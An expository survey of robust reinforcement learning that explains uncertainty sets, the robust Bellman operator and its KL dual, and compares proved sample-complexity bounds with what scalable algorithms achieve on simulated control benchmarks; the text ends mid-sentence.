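# The gap between sample-complexity theory and scalable algorithms in robust reinforcement learning

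## Robust reinforcement learning and the gap in question

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour towards actions that earn more reward. Engineers often train the program in a simulator, where a robot can fall over many times with little harm. The finished controller then has to work on a real machine whose mass, friction or motor response differs from the simulated one, and even a small difference can make it fail. Robust reinforcement learning studies methods that prepare for this mismatch. In its distributionally robust form, the designer specifies a collection of environments around the training environment and looks for the behaviour with the best worst-case performance across them. That behaviour has to work without retraining after deployment.

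Two lines of research on robust reinforcement learning start from the same few definitions. Statisticians and learning theorists prove how many observations are sufficient, and how many are necessary, to find a near-optimal robust behaviour. Their sharpest results are for problems small enough that every situation can be listed in a table. Engineers train neural networks on simulated robots, mostly with methods that have no such proofs.

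### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice. It consists of states, actions, rewards and a transition kernel $P$, the rule giving the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of each next state $s'$ for every state $s$ and action $a$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect from a given starting state, with later rewards counting for less:

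$$V^{\pi}_P(s)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{P}\left[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\;\middle|\;\text{start in }s\,\right].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward received $t$ steps after the start, and $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and below 1, and a reward $t$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^t$. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is a rough measure of how many steps ahead still matter. With $\gamma=0.99$ it is 100 steps, and a reward loses half its weight after about 69. Theorists usually scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so that no value exceeds the effective horizon. The sample counts depend on a power of the horizon. Moving $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the horizon by ten and its cube by a thousand.

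When the kernel is known, finding the best policy requires only computation. The function $Q(s,a)$ gives the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Value iteration starts from any guess at $Q$ and repeatedly replaces each entry with the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) give the standard proof that each pass shrinks the largest error by a factor of $\gamma$ in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. The number of passes needed for a given accuracy therefore grows with the effective horizon but does not depend on the number of states.

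### The worst case as an objective

In robust reinforcement learning the kernel of the training environment is the nominal kernel, written $P^0$. Around it the designer places an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, the collection of kernels against which the policy must hold up. A robust MDP scores each policy by its return under the worst kernel in that set, and the task is to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\;V^{\pi}_P(s).$$

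Iyengar (2005) and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, gave the problem its modern form. Nilim and El Ghaoui work with costs, so they minimise a maximum, but the problem is the same. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, trace the idea to work by Satia and Lave in 1973. Most of the early models bounded the transition probabilities by linear constraints, which required solving a linear program at each iteration and often described statistical uncertainty badly. The 2005 papers used sets that come from statistics and take little computation to optimise over.

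Researchers often read the formula as a game. The designer announces a policy, and an imagined adversary, often called nature, then picks the kernel in the set that is worst for that policy.

The original motive for robust reinforcement learning was estimation error. Suppose an analyst counts transitions in historical data and uses a 95% confidence region around the observed frequencies as the uncertainty set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains that the robust policy then earns at least its computed worst-case value in the true environment with probability at least 95%. Such a set shrinks as data accumulate. In most current work, the set instead represents the difference between the simulator and the world, and the designer chooses a radius that stays fixed however much simulated data is collected. The mathematics is the same in both uses, but the guarantee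 is useful only if the deployed environment lies in the set, and more simulator data cannot establish that.

A robust policy gives up some reward in the ordinary case to protect against the worst case. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002), an earlier report of the same work, measured this tradeoff on randomly generated stopping problems with 100 or 200 states, where the player decides at each step whether to stop and collect a reward or pay to continue. With uncertainty sets at the 95% confidence level, the robust policy gave up about 15% of the reward available under the nominal kernel, but its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times that of the ordinary policy. The results come from three simulation runs, and Iyengar called them preliminary, but they show why the objective attracted interest, since the two policies differed in only a few critical states.

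### How far a kernel may move

Most theoretical work builds the uncertainty set from a distance between probability distributions, and four distances are common. Let $p^0$ be the nominal distribution over next states for some state and action, and $p$ a candidate replacement. The set is a "ball" containing every $p$ within a chosen radius $\sigma$ of $p^0$.

Total variation (TV) is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other:

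$$\mathrm{TV}(p,p^0)=\tfrac12\sum_{s'}\left|p(s')-p^0(s')\right|.$$

The chi-squared divergence squares the differences and divides each by the nominal probability, so that a given change to a rare outcome counts for more than the same change to a common one:

$$\chi^2(p\,\|\,p^0)=\sum_{s'}\frac{\left(p(s')-p^0(s')\right)^2}{p^0(s')}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or relative entropy, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, with the average taken under $p$:

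$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^0)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\frac{p(s')}{p^0(s')}.$$

The Wasserstein distance differs from these three in taking account of where the states lie. It is the least work needed to rearrange one distribution into the other, where work means probability moved times distance travelled:

$$W(p,p^0)=\min_{c}\sum_{x,y}c(x,y)\,d(x,y).$$

Here $d(x,y)$ is a distance between states, and $c$ ranges over all plans for moving the probability mass of $p^0$ to match $p$. Shifting a robot's next position by a millimetre is a tiny change in Wasserstein distance but can be the largest possible change in total variation, which ignores how close the old and new states are.

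The KL and chi-squared divergences are infinite whenever $p$ gives probability to a next state that $p^0$ rules out. A KL ball therefore contains only reweightings of the next states that $p^0$ allows. For example, if a simulated foot never slips, no KL ball around that simulator includes slipping. TV and Wasserstein balls can include such new transitions. The same radius also gives a different amount of robustness under different distances. The standard inequality is $2\,\mathrm{TV}^2\le\mathrm{KL}\le\chi^2$, so a radius of 0.1 is not equivalent across these three.

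### Rectangular sets

A ball for one state and action still has to become a set of whole kernels. The usual way is to let the adversary choose separately in each place, an assumption known as rectangularity. In an sa-rectangular set the worst next-state distribution for each state–action pair can be chosen without regard to any other pair:

$$\mathcal{U}=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal{U}_{s,a}.$$

In an s-rectangular set, the distributions are chosen separately for each state, but those for different actions in the same state may be constrained jointly, so that $\mathcal{U}=\prod_s\mathcal{U}_s$.

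Ou and Bi explain that nature chooses the transition probabilities after seeing the agent's action if the set is sa-rectangular, but before seeing it if the set is s-rectangular. S-rectangular sets therefore generally lead to less conservative policies, and they can also make randomising worthwhile. In a two-state example from Grand-Clément, the best policy takes one of two actions with probability $\sqrt3-1$, about 0.73. For sa-rectangular sets, some deterministic policy is always optimal.

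Grand-Clément also offers a quick test: a set is not s-rectangular if one unknown parameter, such as the friction of a robot's joints, governs the transitions out of two different states. Theorists accept the restriction because without it, even evaluating a single policy's worst case can be NP-hard.

Uncertainty about the kernel can also be static or dynamic. A static kernel is unknown but fixed during an episode, as with the weight of a particular robot, while a dynamic kernel may change at every step, as with a gusting wind. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, found the static problem easier to connect with data but apparently hard to solve, so they solved the dynamic problem as a pessimistic bound on it. Iyengar proved that, for rectangular sets, the two models assign the same value to any policy that depends only on the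 current state. The values can differ for policies with memory, because these can use early transitions to learn about a fixed kernel.

### The robust Bellman operator and its dual

Rectangularity brings back the step-by-step computation of ordinary MDPs. The robust Bellman operator updates a value by assuming the worst permitted next-state distribution. For an sa-rectangular set it is

$$(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal{U}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s'),\qquad V(s')=\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

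The ordinary update is the special case in which $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ contains only $p^0$. Like the ordinary update, the robust update shrinks errors by a factor of $\gamma$ at each pass, so the values converge to the optimal robust values.

The new expense is the inner minimum, a search over distributions on all the states, once for every state–action pair and every pass. For KL balls there is a shortcut. Attach a price $\lambda$ to each unit of KL divergence and let the adversary minimise expected value plus the cost of the divergence used. Setting the derivative with respect to each $p(s')$ to zero gives $\lambda\log\left(p(s')/p^0(s')\right)=-V(s')+\text{constant}$, and hence

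$$p^{*}(s')=\frac{p^0(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\lambda}}{\sum_{x}p^0(x)\,e^{-V(x)/\lambda}}.$$

The worst-case distribution is an exponential reweighting of the nominal one: every next state keeps its nominal probability times a factor that falls as its value rises, and the denominator makes the total come to one. Substituting this back leaves a problem in the single number $\lambda$, the dual form that Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, build into their algorithm:

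$$\min_{\mathrm{KL}(p\|p^0)\le\sigma}\mathbb{E}_{p}[V]=\max_{\lambda\ge0}\left\{-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{p^0}\left[e^{-V/\lambda}\right]-\lambda\sigma\right\}.$$

A large $\lambda$ penalises deviation heavily and keeps the distribution close to nominal. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the probability mass concentrates on the worst next state that the nominal kernel can reach. A bisection search finds the right $\lambda$. TV and chi-squared balls also have one-variable duals. Iyengar timed the chi-squared version on problems with 500 states and ten actions. Robust value iteration needed about as many iterations as standard value iteration and less than twice the time, but at 2,000 states it took nearly five times as long.

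The right-hand side of the dual contains only expectations under $p^0$, so in principle samples from the training environment are enough to estimate the worst case, even if no one has observed it. The reweighting is also useful beyond tabular settings. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) applies the same formula to a collection of simulated models, giving more training weight to those in which the policy does badly.

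### A two-outcome example

Suppose that after some action the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The nominal mean is 9.

A TV ball of radius 0.1 lets the adversary move 0.1 of probability mass from the good state to the bad one. The probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, and the mean drops to 8.

The same distribution lies at KL divergence $0.8\log(0.8/0.9)+0.2\log(0.2/0.1)\approx0.044$ from the nominal one, so a KL ball of about that radius also lowers the mean to 8. The dual gives the same distribution at $\lambda\approx12.3$, where the good state's factor $e^{-10/\lambda}$ is $4/9$ and the bad state's is 1. Multiplying these factors by the nominal probabilities gives 0.4 and 0.1, and dividing by their sum gives 0.8 and 0.2. The radius would be about 0.111 in chi-squared divergence. In Wasserstein distance it would be 0.1 times the distance between the two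 states, which the example does not specify.

Iyengar's confidence regions offer one way to judge how cautious a radius of 0.044 is. With two outcomes, a KL ball of that radius is roughly the 95% confidence region after 43 observations of the transition. A KL radius of $\log 10\approx2.3$ is large enough to allow all the probability to fall on the bad state, which makes the worst-case value 0.

The operator applies the worst case at every step, so even a small loss, such as one point out of nine, accumulates. If each step lowers the expected next value by a fixed amount $c$, the total loss is $c\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or $99c$ when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

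### Data and sample complexity

In practice the learner has no formula for $P^0$, only observed transitions. Chen and colleagues distinguish three ways of getting them. A generative model is a simulator that the learner can query for a next state from any state and action, any number of times. In the offline setting, the learner has a fixed dataset that someone else recorded. It cannot collect more transitions, and some actions may hardly appear in the data. In the online setting, the learner acts in the environment and sees only the states its own actions lead to, so it has to spend some steps exploring.

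Of the three settings, the generative model gives the learner the most access to data, and much of the robust theory assumes it. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, defend it as an idealisation that helps establish benchmarks and fundamental limits, even where no such simulator exists. The standard algorithm samples $N$ next states for each of the $S\times A$ state–action pairs, estimates $P^0$ from the observed frequencies, constructs the uncertainty set around that estimate, and runs robust value iteration.

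Sample complexity is the number of observed transitions needed to find a policy within a chosen error of the best one. In the robust case, a policy $\hat\pi$ has error at most $\varepsilon$ if its worst-case value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable worst-case value in every state, and this must hold with high probability. The algorithm above uses $N\times S\times A$ transitions in total, or a million for 100 states, ten actions and 1,000 draws per pair.

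An upper bound is a proof that some algorithm succeeds with a stated number of samples. A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm can succeed with fewer than some number of samples on the hardest problems in a given class. When the two numbers match to within constant and logarithmic factors, the question of how many samples the class requires is settled, and theorists call the algorithm minimax optimal. The class is nearly always tabular, meaning the algorithm stores a separate value for every state and action and does not generalise between them. Function approximation replaces the table with a parametric function such as a neural network.

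### The claim under examination

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) state the gap most plainly in *RRLS*, which introduces a benchmark called the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite. It has six simulated control tasks in which a policy has to run, hop or balance while quantities such as body mass vary. They note that earlier work has studied robust reinforcement learning through statistics, including sample complexity, and through optimisation, but that these approaches "generally do not directly translate" into algorithms that scale to complex benchmarks.

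Zouitine and colleagues divide practical methods into two groups. Some use transitions from the nominal kernel alone and approximate the inner minimum of the robust Bellman operator, as the dual formulations do. Others sample from environments across the whole uncertainty set, often by training an adversary alongside the policy. They judge the nominal-only methods better founded mathematically but weaker in performance, because these methods cannot use transitions from the rest of the set. Their suite implements only methods that sample the whole set. Domain randomization trains on simulators with randomly drawn parameters to do well on average across them. It does not optimise the worst case, but Zouitine and colleagues acknowledge convincing applications of it.

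Their remark, from June 2024, is an expert judgement in a survey of related work and is not backed by an experiment. The words "generally" and "directly" leave room for exceptions. But the difficulty is easy to see in the suite's humanoid task, which describes each state by 376 numbers. Dividing the range of each number into just two intervals would give a table of about $10^{113}$ states, so any bound proportional to the number of states would be too large to be useful.

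The KL dual has a different problem. It requires an average of $e^{-V/\lambda}$ over next states drawn from the same state and action. A tabular learner can collect many such samples, but a learner following its own trajectory in a continuous task rarely meets the same state twice. With a single observed next state $s'$, the logarithm cancels the exponential and the expression reduces to $V(s')-\lambda\sigma$. Its maximum is at $\lambda=0$, where it equals the ordinary, non-robust value.

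Theory has advanced since 2024, but Chen and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that sharp and complete statistical results exist only in relatively basic settings. They treat the tabular case as a first step towards function approximation.

Closing the gap would take an algorithm that runs on tasks as large as those in the suite and a theorem that covers the algorithm as people actually run it. The theorem's assumptions about the uncertainty set, function class, data and optimisation would have to hold on those tasks, and the number of samples it requires would have to be small enough to collect in practice. The resulting policy should also do better in measured worst cases than domain randomization and other methods without guarantees, or the theorem would be of little use to an engineer. A partial solution may use a formula from the theory, such as the KL dual, without keeping its guarantee,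 or it may extend a guarantee to neural networks under conditions that nobody can check on a robot.

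## What the sample-complexity theorems establish

Most of the tabular theory concerns the standard algorithm for a generative model, which runs robust value iteration on an estimated kernel as if it were exact. The theorems give the number of samples at which this causes little error.

The running example has 1,000 states, ten actions, a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and a target error $\varepsilon$ of 1. No value can exceed 100 here, so the target error is 1% of the largest possible value.

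### The method and its error

*Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2022) separates this method's computing error from its sampling error. The computing error comes from stopping value iteration after a finite number of passes. In the running example, about 1,100 passes bring this error below $\varepsilon/4$.

The rest of the error comes from having only $N$ sampled next states for each state–action pair. The effective horizon $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100 in the example. Next-state values can spread over a range of length $H$, so the average of $N$ independent draws differs from the true mean by roughly $H/\sqrt N$. This error recurs at every step, and about $H$ steps matter, so the error in the value is roughly $H^2/\sqrt N$. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $N\approx H^4/\varepsilon^2$.

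For an ordinary MDP that count is too high, because the next value cannot be as uncertain as possible at every step. The variances of the successive steps add up to the variance of the whole discounted return, which is at most $H^2$. If about $H$ steps share that total, their standard deviations sum to at most about $H^{3/2}$. The error is then $H^{3/2}/\sqrt N$, and $N\approx H^3/\varepsilon^2$ draws per pair are enough. Over all pairs this gives the standard, non-robust rate:

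$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}.$$

Azar, Munos and Kappen proved in 2013 that no algorithm can beat this rate in the worst case, apart from constants and logarithms.

### Removing a factor of S

For total-variation uncertainty sets, Panaganti and Kalathil proved that $S^2A/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ samples are enough. Their bound is larger than the standard rate by a factor of $S/(1-\gamma)$.

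The factor of $S$ comes from a difficulty that ordinary MDPs do not have. For a fixed value function, the sample average is an unbiased estimate of the mean next value. But the worst-case mean is a nonlinear function of the estimated probabilities, so its estimate is biased and the usual inequalities for averages do not apply directly. Panaganti and Kalathil handled this by bounding the error for every possible value function at once. A value function is a list of $S$ numbers, so the number of points in a grid fine enough to represent all such lists is exponential in $S$. The sample bound grows with the logarithm of that number, which gives the factor of $S$.

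Their theorem has explicit constants, which is unusual in this literature. In the running example, its bound is about $2\times10^{18}$ samples for 95% confidence, roughly 1,900 times the $10^{15}$ that the formula gives without constants and logarithms. They could not say whether the extra factors were fundamental.

Wenhao Yang and colleagues proved a similar upper bound in 2022, which scales with $S^2A$ and has an extra factor of $1/\sigma^2$. That factor goes to infinity as the radius $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, even though the problem then becomes an ordinary MDP. Their lower bound grew only linearly in $S$. Because the upper bounds were above the rate for ordinary MDPs and the lower bounds were no higher than it, nobody could tell whether robustness made learning harder or easier.

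Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, answered the question for TV sets. They proved that the same basic method succeeds with

$$\frac{SA\,H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\min\{H,\,1/\sigma\}$$

samples, up to constants and logarithms, and that no algorithm can do better over almost the whole range of $\sigma$. To remove the factor of $S$ they used a leave-one-out argument. The trouble with a learned value function is that it depends on the same samples that the learner uses to average it. For each state, the proof therefore introduces an auxiliary problem that ignores the samples from that state. Its value function is close to the learned one but independent of those samples, so the ordinary inequality for a single fixed function applies.

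### Why robustness can make learning cheaper or dearer

Under TV sets, the robust problem needs fewer samples than the ordinary one as soon as $\sigma$ exceeds $1-\gamma$. The reason is that a TV adversary makes states more alike. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the highest and lowest robust values. From any state, the adversary can move a share $\sigma$ of the probability to the worst state in the whole table. A good state can therefore be ahead by at most one unit of immediate reward, plus whatever part of its advantage survives the adversary and the discount:

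$$\Delta\le 1+\gamma(1-\sigma)\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma+\gamma\sigma}.$$

With $\sigma=0.1$ in the running example, $\Delta$ is at most about 9, whereas without an adversary it could be close to 100. $\Delta$ then replaces one factor of $H$ in the variance argument, so $N\approx H^2\Delta/\varepsilon^2$ draws per pair are enough.

Shi and colleagues describe robustness in this case as almost free. That is right for sample counts, but the adversary also shrinks the differences in value between states, so the same error is coarser relative to them. An error of 1 is 1% of the largest conceivable value, but about 11% of the largest possible difference between two states under the adversary.

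Chi-squared sets have the opposite effect. There Shi and colleagues proved an upper bound of

$$\frac{SA(1+\sigma)}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2},$$

which their lower bound matches when $\sigma$ is around 1. At that radius the robust problem needs $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as many samples as the ordinary one, a factor of 100 in the example.

A case with two outcomes shows why. Suppose a bad outcome has nominal probability $q$. Within a TV ball the adversary can raise it to $q+\sigma$. Within a chi-squared ball it can raise it to

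$$q+\sqrt{\sigma q(1-q)}.$$

If a bad outcome has nominal probability $q=0.0001$ and the chi-squared radius is 1, its worst-case probability is 0.0101, about a hundred times the nominal one. If the learner wrongly estimates $q$ as 0.0002, the worst-case probability becomes 0.0143, so an error of 0.0001 grows 42-fold to 0.0042. Under TV, the error stays at 0.0001. A chi-squared learner must therefore estimate the probabilities of rare bad outcomes much more precisely, and in the hardest problems it does not get the reduction from $H^4$ to $H^3$.

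The sample complexity for chi-squared uncertainty sets is not fully settled. When the radius $\sigma$ is not close to 1, the upper and lower bounds can differ by a power of the horizon. The lower bound also rises, falls and rises again as $\sigma$ grows, and it is unclear how much of this pattern comes from the problem itself and how much from the proof.

### KL sets

A KL adversary also magnifies rare outcomes, and the first bounds were enormous. Panaganti and Kalathil's bound has a factor of order $e^{1/(1-\gamma)}$, or about $10^{43}$ in the running example. Later proofs replaced the exponential with powers of $1/p$, where $p$ is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal kernel.

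In November 2026 Wang and colleagues, whose algorithm uses the KL dual, tightened the bounds again. For radii up to 1 they proved that

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\left(\min\left\{e^{2\sigma/p},\,1+\frac{2\sqrt\sigma}{p},\,\frac2p\right\}+\frac{\sqrt\sigma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

samples are enough, up to constants and logarithms. If $\sigma$ is below both $p$ and $(1-\gamma)^2$, the bracket is no more than a constant and the standard rate returns. No earlier KL bound did this, but the condition is strict. In the running example $\sigma$ would have to be below 0.0001, and a ball that small allows very little change in the environment.

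For radii between $1-\gamma$ and $\log(1/p)$, Wang and colleagues also proved a lower bound, equal to the standard rate times

$$\max\left\{1,\ \frac{\sigma e^{\sigma}}{1-\gamma},\ \frac{\sigma^2(1-\gamma)}{p}\right\}.$$

Learning against a KL adversary is therefore provably harder than ordinary learning at a radius of around 1. When $p$ is at least $1-\gamma$, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at most $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, which is ten in the example. The gap can be larger for smaller $p$.

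Once the radius reaches $\log(1/p)$, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst next state that the nominal kernel allows. The exact probabilities then no longer matter, and the learner only has to find out which next states are possible. An outcome of probability $p$ takes about $1/p$ draws to appear. The rate becomes $SA/p$, with no dependence on $\varepsilon$, so the most pessimistic KL problem is among those that need the fewest samples.

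### S-rectangular sets

All these results let the adversary react to the agent's action. Li, Wang and Si (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use an inventory example to show why that may be unrealistic. A shop orders stock before it knows the demand. An sa-rectangular adversary can make demand low after a large order and high after a small one, even though customers don't know the size of the order. An s-rectangular adversary can change the distribution of demand but cannot tailor it to the order.

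Such sets are harder to analyse because the best policy may randomise, so the proof has to control the error over a continuum of policies. Earlier bounds for KL and chi-squared sets grew at least as fast as $S^2A^2$. Li and colleagues proved

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\,p\,\varepsilon^2}$$

for KL and a related family of divergences, at any positive radius. The abstract gives the rate without the factor $1/p$, which the paper's own comparison of bounds includes. "Near-optimal" here refers to the dependence on $S$, $A$ and $\varepsilon$. The only lower bound that Li and colleagues could cite for s-rectangular sets is for chi-squared divergence, and it has a lower power of the horizon.

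### Average reward

A machine that runs indefinitely has no natural discount factor, and its owner may care about the long-run average reward per step. The bias span then plays the role of the horizon. It measures how much more total reward the best starting state yields than the worst before both settle to the same long-run average. Let $H_0$ be the span for the nominal problem and $H_\sigma$ for the robust one.

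In August 2026 Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, proved matching upper and lower bounds for TV sets. The rate is

$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2}\times\begin{cases}\min\{H_0,H_\sigma\} & \text{if }\varepsilon\text{ is above about }\sigma H_0,\\[2pt] \min\{H_0,H_\sigma\}+\sigma H_\sigma^2 & \text{if }\varepsilon\text{ is below it.}\end{cases}$$

Some policy that is optimal for the nominal kernel loses at most $\sigma H_0$ per step in the worst case, so a learner whose target error is above the threshold can ignore the adversary. Below the threshold, the extra term adds to the number of samples it needs. Suppose both spans are 100, $\sigma$ is 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 per step, which adds up to the running example's error of 1 over 100 steps. The ordinary problem then takes about $10^{10}$ samples and the robust one about $10^{11}$.

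So TV robustness requires more samples in this setting, although Shi and colleagues found that it requires fewer. The results differ because Shi and colleagues give every state–action pair the same radius $\sigma$, while Yang and colleagues allow any radius up to $\sigma$. If every radius equals $\sigma$, the adversary can send the agent to the worst state from anywhere, and the argument for $\Delta$ limits $H_\sigma$ to $1/\sigma$. The extra term $\sigma H_\sigma^2$ is then no larger than $H_\sigma$, so the additional sample requirement disappears. If some pairs have a radius of zero, $H_\sigma$ can be arbitrarily large. This second case, which requires more samples, applies when an engineer trusts the simulator in some states but not in others.

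These theorems also need assumptions about how the system moves between states. Yang and colleagues assume that every policy, under every kernel in the set, produces a chain with a single recurring group of states. For KL sets, Zijun Chen and colleagues had assumed in 2025 that all such chains also lose dependence on their starting state at a uniform rate. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and Si, September 2026) weakens these conditions. It requires only that, in the nominal environment, some policy can get from any recurring state to any other. This is enough for KL sets of small enough radius and for TV and Wasserstein sets of any positive radius. The result covers both kinds of rectangularity, but the number of samples needed to learn a policy grows with $H_\sigma^2/p^2$. This is a serious drawback for TV sets, where Yang and colleagues' sample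 count does not depend on $p$.

### Q-learning

A method that estimates the kernel stores up to $S^2A$ probabilities, or ten million in the running example. Q-learning stores only the $SA$ entries of $Q$. After each observed transition, it moves $Q(s,a)$ a small step towards $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. On average this target equals the ordinary Bellman update, so the noise cancels over many steps. The average does not equal the robust update, because the observed $s'$ comes from the nominal kernel rather than the worst-case one.

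Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning*, gave the first finite bound for a method of this kind, using KL sets. The KL dual contains the logarithm of an average, and estimating it from small batches introduces a bias that averaging over more batches does not remove. Their algorithm draws a batch of random size and computes the dual on the whole batch and on each half. It then corrects the estimate by the difference between the whole-batch result and the average of the two half-batch results, giving more weight to large batches because they are rarer. On average, these corrections remove the bias exactly, and each update uses about ten draws per state-action pair.

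The bound is

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\varepsilon^2\,p^6\,\sigma^4},$$

and it holds only for small radii. With $p=0.01$ the radius can be at most about 0.005, and the running example would take about $10^{35}$ samples. Much of this comes from the analysis. Wang and colleagues themselves expected the factor $1/\sigma^4$ to be unnecessary, and in their simulations the error grew with the horizon as if the exponent were 4 and not 5.

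*Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Distributionally Robust Q-Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, confirmed part of this. It removed the dependence on $\sigma$ and reduced the rate to $SA/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2p^3)$, still for adversaries of limited power. In the example, that is $10^{18}$ samples.

Jiao and Li (2025), in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a paper they revised in October 2026, turned to TV sets, which permit a neater trick. The worst distribution in a TV ball takes probability away from the best next states and gives it to the worst one. The learner can imitate this with nominal samples: if the observed next state has a value above some threshold, it substitutes a fixed bad state. With a generative model the resulting rate is

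$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}\,\varepsilon^2},$$

one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ above the best possible. Ordinary Q-learning has the same handicap, and there it is provably unavoidable.

The algorithm also works on a single recorded trajectory, with $1/\mu_{\min}$ replacing $SA$ in the main term, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the long-run share of time the trajectory spends on its least-visited state–action pair. For chi-squared sets, the earlier single-trajectory bound that Jiao and Li cite contains $1/\mu_{\min}^9$. The progress since 2023 is large, but part of it comes from moving to TV sets, which are easier. A TV adversary does not magnify errors about rare outcomes, so one would not expect $p$ to matter. Nobody has yet proved a comparable rate for the KL version.

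### What the numbers come to

For the running example, without constants or logarithms, the proved upper bounds are:

| Problem | Rate | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ | $10^{10}$ |
| TV, $\sigma=0.1$ | $SA/((1-\gamma)^2\sigma\varepsilon^2)$ | $10^{9}$ |
| TV, $\sigma=0.1$, Q-learning | $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\sigma\varepsilon^2)$ | $10^{11}$ |
| Chi-squared, $\sigma=1$ | $SA(1+\sigma)/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ | $2\times10^{12}$ |
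| KL, $\sigma=0.1$, $p=0.01$ | $SA\sqrt\sigma/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ | $3\times10^{11}$ |
| KL, $\sigma\ge4.6$, $p=0.01$ | $SA/p$ | $10^{6}$ |
| S-rectangular KL, $p=0.01$ | $SA/((1-\gamma)^4p\,\varepsilon^2)$ | $10^{14}$ |

The TV upper bound holds for errors up to about 3.2, so a billion samples are enough at $\varepsilon=1$. The theorem does not show that this many are necessary, because the matching lower bound covers only errors up to about 0.05. Both bounds apply at $\varepsilon=0.04$, where the formula gives about $6\times10^{11}$ samples.

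A problem with 1,000 states is small compared with Hopper, a standard simulated task in which a one-legged robot has to hop forward. The robot's state consists of 11 numbers and its action of 3. Cutting each number's range into ten intervals gives $10^{11}$ states and $10^3$ actions. The standard rate is then $10^{14}\times10^6=10^{20}$ samples, and the TV rate with $\sigma=0.1$ is $10^{19}$. Benchmark runs last about five million steps, so a run could visit at most one in 20 million state–action pairs.

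A lower-bound proof constructs problems that are as hard as possible, so it does not show that Hopper needs $10^{20}$ samples. In the TV case, Shi and colleagues build two problems that look almost the same to the learner but have different best policies. With too few samples, every algorithm fails on at least one of them with probability at least 1/8. The required number of samples is proportional to $SA$ because the class of problems is unstructured, and what happens at one state-action pair may have no bearing on any other. By contrast, if a robot's knee bends by a slightly different angle, its next position is usually slightly different too, so one observation is informative about nearby pairs.

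Ordinary deep reinforcement learning learns to hop within a few million steps, about thirteen orders of magnitude below the standard tabular rate. The mismatch between tabular theory and practice on Hopper therefore also exists in non-robust reinforcement learning. Bounds with function approximation try to exploit structure by replacing $SA$ with a measure of the functions' complexity. A learner without a generative model faces further lower bounds because it has to reach informative states by itself.

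### Experiments and the deployment environment

The experiments accompanying these theorems are small, and most of them check a predicted rate of convergence. Wang and colleagues tested their 2023 algorithm on a four-state problem built to be hard for Q-learning and on an inventory problem with eight stock levels. Li and colleagues also used an inventory problem, along with a theoretical worst case. Lu and colleagues checked that the error falls as one over the square root of the sample size. Shi and colleagues report no experiments, and the November 2026 KL paper has none in its main text.

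Panaganti and Kalathil went further and measured robustness. In their first problem, a gambler bets on coin flips until reaching \$100 or losing everything. They trained policies with a heads probability of 0.6 and then lowered it. The non-robust policy's performance dropped sharply, while the robust policy performed consistently better. With enough samples per state-action pair (they tried 100, 500 and 3,000), the learned policy closely matched the exact robust optimum. The results were similar on FrozenLake, a slippery 8-by-8 grid, after they made the surface less predictable and added random actions.

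These tests also involve something that the theorems leave out. Let $P^{\text{real}}$ be the kernel of the deployment environment and $\hat\pi$ the learned policy. An engineer would like to rely on the chain

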